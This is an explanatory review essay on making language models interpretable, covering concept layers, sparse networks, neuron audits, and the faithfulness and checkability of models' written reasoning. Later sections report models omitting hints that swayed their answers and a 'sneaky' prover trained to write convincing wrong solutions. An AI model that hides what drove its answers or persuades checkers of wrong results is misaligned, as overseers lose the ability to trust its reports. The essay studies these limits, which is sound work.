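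The network that computes $h$, which contains nearly all the weights, is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and promise faithful answers only to particular questions about an output, such as where it came from. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model that can trace its words to its training data, but the method retrieves training passages that resemble the output, and the later paper does not claim that those passages caused it.

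### Does the cost stay fixed?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer has a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow as models get larger. They trained four families of model to test this: a standard left-to-right model and a diffusion model, each with and without the concept layer. Every family had four computing budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. At each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, with more text for the smaller ones, and fitted a curve to find the best size and the lowest loss $L^*$. They then fitted a power law to the four lowest losses,

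$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$$

where $C$ is the budget. With an exponent $\alpha_L$ of −0.060, ten times more compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.060} \approx 0.87$. A similar exponent describes how fast the best model size grows. A separate fit to all the models estimated a floor that the loss would approach with unlimited weights and text.

| Family | Exponent for loss | Exponent for best size | Loss floor (90% interval) |
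|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 0.528 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 0.621 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The fixed amount that Madsen and colleagues describe is a shift in the exponents, so the gap in loss between two families changes as compute increases. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 15% in both families with concepts, compared with 13% in the plain left-to-right family and 11% in the plain diffusion family. Taken literally, the fits mean that the readable models eventually overtake the plain ones. The readable models also have lower floors, which is consistent with this, although the intervals for the floors are very wide and overlap within each pair.

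That is possible, since the labels give the concept models information that the others lack. But Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to a handicap in the smallest concept models. The library has the same 33,732 concepts at every size, so the concept layer makes up 89% of the smallest network, which has about 9 million weights, but only about 4% of the network with 8 billion. The small models therefore do worse than they should, and the handicap fades as the models grow, which makes their loss fall faster. This explains the steeper slope, but it also weakens the conclusion, because a handicap that shrinks over the tested range could hide another disadvantage that grows with size.

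The range of compute is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude mentioned in the paper's abstract. The budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for the plain families, a factor of 17, and from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ for the concept families, a factor of 31. Only $10^{19}$ and $3 \times 10^{19}$ were used for both, although the plain families' $10^{20}$ is close to the concept families' $1.1 \times 10^{20}$. With a trend fitted to four budgets, it is hard to tell a constant gap from one that slowly widens.

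The most useful number would be the difference in loss between a plain model and a concept model with the same compute. The scaling analysis plots the losses of all four families but gives no figure for this difference, and neither the exponents nor the floors can supply it. The size matters because a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute to remove. Suppose that a plain left-to-right model had a loss of 3.0 and the concept model 3.1. With an exponent of −0.070, the concept model would need

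$$\left(\frac{3.1}{3.0}\right)^{1/0.070} \approx 1.6$$

times as much compute to catch up. Someone looking at a chart might call that gap negligible, while someone paying for the training would not. The budgets also leave out the cost of labelling the corpus, though this is probably modest. Running the labelling network, with 0.6 billion weights, over 1.5 trillion pieces of text would add roughly 2% to the cost of training Steerling-8B.

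Madsen and colleagues used the small models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which was trained with about 250 times more compute than the largest budget in the test. The fit with a floor predicted 2.61 and a simple power law predicted about 2.25, while the actual loss was 2.72. The closer prediction is good evidence that concept models improve in a regular way with scale. It can't show whether the concepts raise the loss by the same amount at every scale, because Steerling-8B wasn't compared with a plain model of the same size trained in the same way.

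They also claim that interpretability itself improves with scale, and all four of their measures do improve across the small models. The evidence from the 8-billion-weight model is more mixed. One measure tracks how much the known and unknown concepts overlap, and lower is better. The model scored 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by the fit based on compute alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted by the fit based on model size and amount of text. The second fit had matched the small models better.

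The measure of how well the model detects concepts is also hard to interpret. At 8 billion weights, the model's loss on this task is 0.002. But a passage typically has about eight of the 33,732 labels, so a model that gave every concept the same probability, $8/33{,}732$, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Both losses are low because nearly all concepts are absent from nearly all passages, and those absences are easy to predict.

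### Steerling-8B against other models

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests, including multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Six open models of similar size average between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues say Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of these models, which used between 2 and 16 times more training compute. That is correct for the six models' average of 57.8%, but the best of them, OLMo 2, scores almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B.

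Steerling-8B has a higher average score than two of the six, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but its average would be lower than both of theirs without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Steerling-8B scores 44.4% on that test, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2 7B and 17.4% for DeepSeek 7B. It scored 14.0% before Guide Labs continued its training on a mixture with more mathematics and code.

The gap is larger in the version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions, which is the one most people would use. It averages 33.6% on six tests, while five comparable models average 45.4%, so it scores about a quarter below its peers rather than a tenth.

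None of these gaps isolates the effect of the concept layer, because the other models learned from different and mostly larger bodies of text, and Guide Labs made training mistakes unrelated to concepts. For much of the main training run, the procedure hid too many words at a time, and scores on general knowledge fell until a later phase recovered most of the loss. Better data and a smoother run might have narrowed the gaps, but because of these same problems, the tests can't establish that the architecture preserves accuracy.

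Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) sets out the approach, and a later revision presents Steerling-8B as its demonstration. Adebayo wrote it as the company's chief executive, and he also co-wrote the scaling study. Guide Labs has released software for running the model but not the code for training it, so outside researchers cannot simply repeat the comparison. It is reasonable to conclude that a language model with a concept layer can match ordinary open models from a few years ago, but no one has publicly measured how much performance it loses at equal compute.

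### Networks made mostly of zeros

Guide Labs leaves the main network unchanged and adds a readable step at the end. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make the inside of the network readable as well.

In an ordinary network, every unit connects to many others, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and reuses each unit for many concepts. Gao and colleagues wanted to make this spreading impossible by limiting each unit to a few connections, so that training strongly favors keeping each concept in one place.

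They trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, the model must close a piece of text in code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The algorithm switched off units by fixing them at their average activity, and stopped when it could remove no more without the task loss rising above 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86% ($e^{-0.15}$).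 The part that remains is called a circuit. Its size is the number of connections in it, so a smaller circuit gives a person less to follow.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on Python code. When the team instead switched off the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the tasks collapsed. So the circuits are both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least under this method of switching units off. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this method is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

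### Following a circuit

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections, and it fully explains how the model does the task, down to the individual weights. An early layer contains one unit that becomes active at any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, the part of a network that fetches information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the current position. The model then writes a double mark if that value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

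A harder task is to decide whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model detects each opening bracket and averages this signal over the text so far. If the average is high enough, it writes two brackets.

Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but among 100 pieces they give only 0.02, which may fall below the threshold. When they tested the complete model on longer lists, it started to close nested lists with one bracket instead of two. They could also cause the opposite error, making it close a simple list with two brackets, by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

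This result is impressive because the researchers found the weakness by reading the mechanism and only then checked it on data. The doctors who noticed the asthma rule did something similar, but their rule was already in plain words, while the researchers first had to work out what the units meant. That took about a day of a researcher's time for each circuit. The team fully examined only three of the 20 tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. In one of the three, about whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, they could describe the main steps but not every part.

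Reading a circuit is also easier than finding it. The parts involved in closing quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, so someone might have found it just by following connections. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some smaller parts that the team left out of its description add 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without the task to guide the search.

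### What sparsity costs

In a controlled experiment with the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss, so the model became more readable but performed worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both the loss and the circuits. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each unit has fewer of them. A developer can therefore make a model more readable without losing accuracy by making it larger.

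Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. One reason is that the training procedure still calculates an update for every weight, including those it immediately sets back to zero. Another is that many units end up doing nothing. Better methods could reduce this extra compute somewhat, but the researchers do not expect sparse networks of this kind ever to be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones, because there are basic limits on how efficiently they can run.

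For comparison, the hypothetical gap of 0.1 in the concept model's loss would correspond to 1.6 times more compute. We don't know how much extra compute the model actually needs, but a model that needed a hundred times more would be unlikely to come as close to its peers as Steerling-8B does.

The sparse models are also very small. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and their most ambitious goal is a readable model as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Even in small models, more complicated tasks involve units that do several things at once. The team also says that a more capable model may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, which would limit any method of this kind.

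Because a readable frontier model is out of reach, Gao and colleagues explored using sparse models to study ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with small layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test on predicting a colon at the end of a line of code worked less well. The team calls these results preliminary.

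*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examines single weights instead of circuits. It applies the same tests to OpenAI's sparse coding model, to a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation of their own, far more than in the dense ones. This supports the idea that sparsity makes the parts of a network meaningful, and the tests didn't require choosing a task first. The finding doesn't change the size of the models or the compute they need.

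### Readable topics and readable steps

Steerling-8B is large enough to answer questions, and its users can see which topics raised a word's score for almost any text. They cannot see why the network assigned those topics or how it combined them with the rest of the text. In a sparse model, a researcher can follow a decision from input to output, but so far only for a few very simple decisions about Python code.

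Guide Labs chose and named its concepts before training, then trained the model to use them. A user can therefore see a concept's name immediately, but the name may be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI trained its model to have simple units, which people interpreted afterwards. This takes far more work, but the interpretation has to fit what the unit does, and researchers can test it by predicting how the model will behave on new inputs.

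Suppose a language model rated the risk of pneumonia patients from their notes and had picked up the harmful pattern about asthma. A concept layer might show that "asthma" had lowered the "high risk" score, and a doctor who saw this would know something was wrong. But the layer would not show whether the model had responded to the diagnosis, the treatment or some phrase that often appears with both. Tracing the connections in a sparse model could settle that in principle, but no one has built a sparse model that can read medical notes.

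## Reading an ordinary language model after training

Most developers train their language models without a concept layer or a limit on connections, so anyone trying to understand such a model has to start from the finished network. Researchers disagree about why this is hard. Some think training tangles a network's concepts together, so that its individual parts have no clear meaning. Others think the parts do have meanings, but people have lacked the tools to find them. Nick Cammarata rejected the first view, which he had helped to establish, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

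### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A neuron in a network takes in many numbers and puts out one, its activation. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network and see which ones activate it most. This gave puzzling results in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account from 2023, describes a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

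The leading explanation was superposition, the spreading of concepts over shared neurons that OpenAI's sparse networks were meant to prevent. Each concept has its own pattern of activations across several neurons. In the smallest example, two neurons represent three concepts:

$$c_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad c_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The numbers in each pair are the activations of the two neurons. Drawn as arrows, the three patterns point 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the current activations by that concept's pattern and adds up the results. If only $c_1$ is present, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks set negative numbers to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, correctly showing only $c_1$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both present, their totals are each 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel and the network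 detects nothing.

The scheme therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs. Few sentences, for example, mention both volcanoes and tax law. A model with thousands of neurons has room for far more patterns that barely interfere with one another. But someone who watches a single neuron will see it respond to unrelated concepts.

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one theory of its cause. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. If the superposition theory is wrong, neurons may be easier to read than they look.

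### Untangling the concepts with a second network

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the patterns before they can interpret anything. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. It takes the list of activations $h$ from one layer and turns it into a much longer list $z$, which has one number for each possible feature. Training pushes nearly all of these numbers to zero, and the autoencoder has to rebuild $h$ from the few that remain:

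$$\min\ \lVert h - (W_d z + b_d)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, which penalizes every active feature. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$, usually with a limit on the size of $W_d$, because otherwise a tiny $z$ and a huge $W_d$ would avoid the penalty. Afterwards a person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature was strongest and names it.

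A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features for a person to read but makes the reconstruction worse. To measure how much the reconstruction loses, researchers replace the model's own activations with it and run the rest of the network as usual. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

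Researchers can use the method without accepting that loss, because they can study the features separately and leave GPT-4 unchanged. The figure is better read as a measure of how incomplete the explanation is. The features left out enough of GPT-4's activity to cancel the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute.

The features researchers did find were also less clear than their names suggested. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a later account from the same blog, describes the disappointment that had set in by 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A feature named "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

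Sparse autoencoders find features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores are often too similar to distinguish these features from a trained model's. This is another reason for caution, because some nameable features may reflect patterns in the text that almost any network would preserve.

### The cat and car neuron

Cammarata returned to the neuron that had responded to cats and cars and proposed that it detects a single feature, a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. This explanation makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings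 Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

Cammarata also withdrew the example that had introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector fed into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in an unusual combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination.

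His strongest evidence comes from retraining the model. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he added design improvements that have since become common, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron, but the concepts became broader instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular cars.

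Cammarata thinks most remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated patterns because the reader hasn't translated the text it responds to. The commentary *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

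If neurons really are readable, researchers can avoid the reconstruction problem. Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers can study them without replacing their activity with an approximation.

### What the 90% figure counts

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting the ends separately is reasonable because they can have opposite effects on the output, but it gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two ends of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each end ($0.9^2$).

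The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and the technology of the period. Cammarata says the percentage also changes with what a person counts as one thing. He advises against giving the number much weight and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

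In 2023 a project that he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Going from 1.7% to 90% looks like an extraordinary advance, but *I Can See Everything* warns that the two figures aren't comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. With 500 neurons the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way:

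$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

So chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7%. A change in what counts as interpretable could explain some of it, and a larger sample would not rule that out.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

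A loose definition could mislead someone. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin. The proposed link is that Italy manufactures or grows them all. A clever person, or a language model told to keep looking, can find a link between almost any four things. To test the Italian link, a researcher would have to check whether the neuron responds to other Italian products but not to kiwifruit from New Zealand.

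### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports tests of this kind on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, is the technical companion to his essay. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model then tried to predict a neuron's behaviour from its description.

The predictions of whether a neuron would fire in a passage were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random texts. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom has anything to do with a given neuron's subject. The result is also a poor guide to how often the neuron fires when the description predicts it will. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right 95% of the time both for passages where it does and for passages where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages,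 the predictor would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire strongly in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues checked whether the description captured what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then filled in its strong activations with values that a language model had worked out from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result is good evidence that the descriptions are largely faithful when a neuron fires strongly, but it concerns one neuron at a time. If someone replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions, errors in one layer would feed into the next, and the total error could be much larger.

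The team also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the layers they studied, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Of the later results, this is the most comparable to OpenAI's for GPT-4. If loss falls with compute at the rate Madsen and colleagues found for their plain left-to-right models, a 2.9% rise would cancel a 1.6-fold increase in compute ($1.029^{1/0.060} \approx 1.6$), compared with the tenfold increase lost in GPT-4.

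The conversion is rough because the models differ and the rate comes from much smaller ones. The methods also differ, since OpenAI rebuilt GPT-4's activity from features that people could try to name, while Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations at their exact values. Their result shows that a reader can ignore most of the activity at any moment with little loss, but still has to explain the rest. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

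Goodfire, the start-up behind both the essay and the companion paper, specialises in interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so similar conclusions from other groups matter. Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, tracing a computation through neurons need not produce a longer list of parts than tracing it through those features.

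*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

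Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts in different contexts, so this does not show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

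### What a name does and doesn't establish

Even an accurate name for a feature or neuron may show only that some information is present in the model, when a user wants to know whether it affects the output. Researchers often look for information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activations. To build one for cats, they can average the activations from many texts about cats and measure how closely new activations match that average. A probe might show that an essay-grading model represents whether the writer is a native speaker. This would not show that the information affects the grade, because the probe may detect something that the grading model never uses.

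To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) describes an example from 2024, when Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge even in answers to unrelated questions, so the feature can influence what the model writes. But to find out whether it contributed to a particular ordinary answer, they would have to switch it off in that case.

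Testing every part of a large model in this way would take too long, so researchers often use attribution, which estimates each part's contribution to an output. A common method multiplies the part's activation $a_i$ by the slope of the output $y$ at that point:

$$\text{contribution of } i \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

The estimate can fail badly when two parts do the same job. Suppose a score is $y = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2)$ and both activations are 1. A small change to either one leaves the score at 1, so the slopes are zero and the method gives both parts zero contribution. Switching off either part alone also leaves the score at 1, but switching off both drops it to zero. Language models have many overlapping parts, as Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests, so a low attribution is weak evidence that a part doesn't matter.

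Explaining a whole output is harder still, because researchers must show how the parts work together and have some assurance that nothing important is missing. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda's main worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, which no one could guess from either neuron's name. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in 2024, when it said that mapping a model's features was not enough to explain all its computations.

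Other critics think the essay has given the public too hopeful an impression. In Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as someone can know what most words in a language mean and still be unable to follow a book written in it. But both figures are hard to verify, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand.

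In June 2026, West and Horvitz warned that understanding of AI was falling behind its capabilities. The following month, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) likewise judged in their review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, that current methods are far from explaining everything language models do. Cammarata's findings are consistent with both views, because a network can be readable in principle even when developers build new ones faster than anyone reads them.

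Cammarata gives reasons to think the readers could catch up. Larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. AI agents could also do much of the work. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, but the main results in the companion paper come from a model with about 35 billion. He describes as highly speculative the idea that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

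Reliable labels for what individual neurons respond to would already be useful to an examination board. If a grading model had a neuron that responded to a regional dialect, the board could switch it off and see whether any marks changed. Explaining to a student why an essay got a 3 instead of a 4 would require much more than labels, because the answer could depend on thousands of neurons and how they affected one another.

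## When a model explains itself in words

A student who wants to know why an essay got a 3 could ask the model. Most language models will reply with a fluent explanation that mentions real features of the essay. Many also write out steps, called reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without access to the model's weights, so it is the only explanation most teachers and scientists will see.

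A model predicts each piece of text from everything written so far, so reasoning written before an answer, such as a score, can affect that answer, while an explanation requested afterward cannot. Either kind may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A model learns what explanations look like from human writing, and later training often rewards only the result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, rewarded correct answers in the right format without directly considering what the reasoning contained. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that an explanation can seem convincing and still miss what produced the output.

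### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers usually don't know the true reasons for a model's answer, so they have nothing to compare its explanation with. Hint experiments get around this by adding a reason that the researchers know about. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep the ones it answers correctly.
2. Ask these again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it.
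3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

The score is the share of switches in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right, and the hint makes it switch its answer on 40 of them. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those cases, the score is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

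The type of question also affects the test's accuracy. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that changes its correct answer for a reason unrelated to the hint will pick the hinted option about a third of the time by chance. The test would then count not mentioning the hint as a failure, even though the hint had no influence. Such coincidences are much rarer with open-ended questions.

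In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

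Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint appealed to models' tendency to agree with people, the rate across all the models was only 53.9%.

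These rates also depend on the method used to classify acknowledgements. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. So differences of a few points between models mean little, and the higher rates of 2026 don't prove that newer models are more faithful than those of 2025. Even the best model in Young's test left out about one in ten of the hints that influenced its answers.

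Users may see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning models write before answering with their final answers. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The count relied on keywords, so it includes reasoning that refers to the hint without admitting its influence. Still, a teacher who reads only the final answer will miss many of these mentions. Many commercial services don't show the full reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because developers can get only summaries of these models' reasoning.

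A school could run a hint experiment on its own grading model by adding a sentence about the student's previous mark to each essay. If the scores changed and the explanations never mentioned the previous mark, the school would know the explanations were incomplete. Explanations that did mention it could still omit other influences the school had not tested.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

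People sometimes don't need to know how a model found its answer, as long as they can check it. A mathematics teacher can verify a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is right. The paper distinguishes this from an account of how the model reasoned, so a legible solution need not be a faithful explanation.

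A team at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested how well people could judge whether solutions from several stages of a model's training were correct. The 75 participants had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions from each stage were correct. The study excluded four people whose judgements were no better than guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many mistakes on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. They were also slower, and their accuracy fell most on problems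 that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for accuracy and legibility together. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. In the main experiment the verifier had received about a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute. Each round had two phases:

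1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to write solutions that get high scores from the verifier. Its instructions assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role, the reward favours correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role it favours incorrect ones.

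The next verifier then trains on the incorrect solutions and learns to reject them. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's examples change.

For a solution that the verifier scores at $V$, let $V'$ be $V$ minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

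where $s$ is 1 if the solution suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. In the helpful role, a correct solution scoring 2 points above average earns 2, and an incorrect one with the same score loses 2. A correct solution with a below-average score loses 1, exactly as an incorrect one would. The prover therefore gains nothing from a right answer that the verifier finds unconvincing, which may be one reason why it ended up less accurate than a prover rewarded for correctness alone.

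Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. But its accuracy rose only half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% with training for checkability and 80% without it. If the rise to 60% was half the rise to 80%, the original model's accuracy was about 40%.

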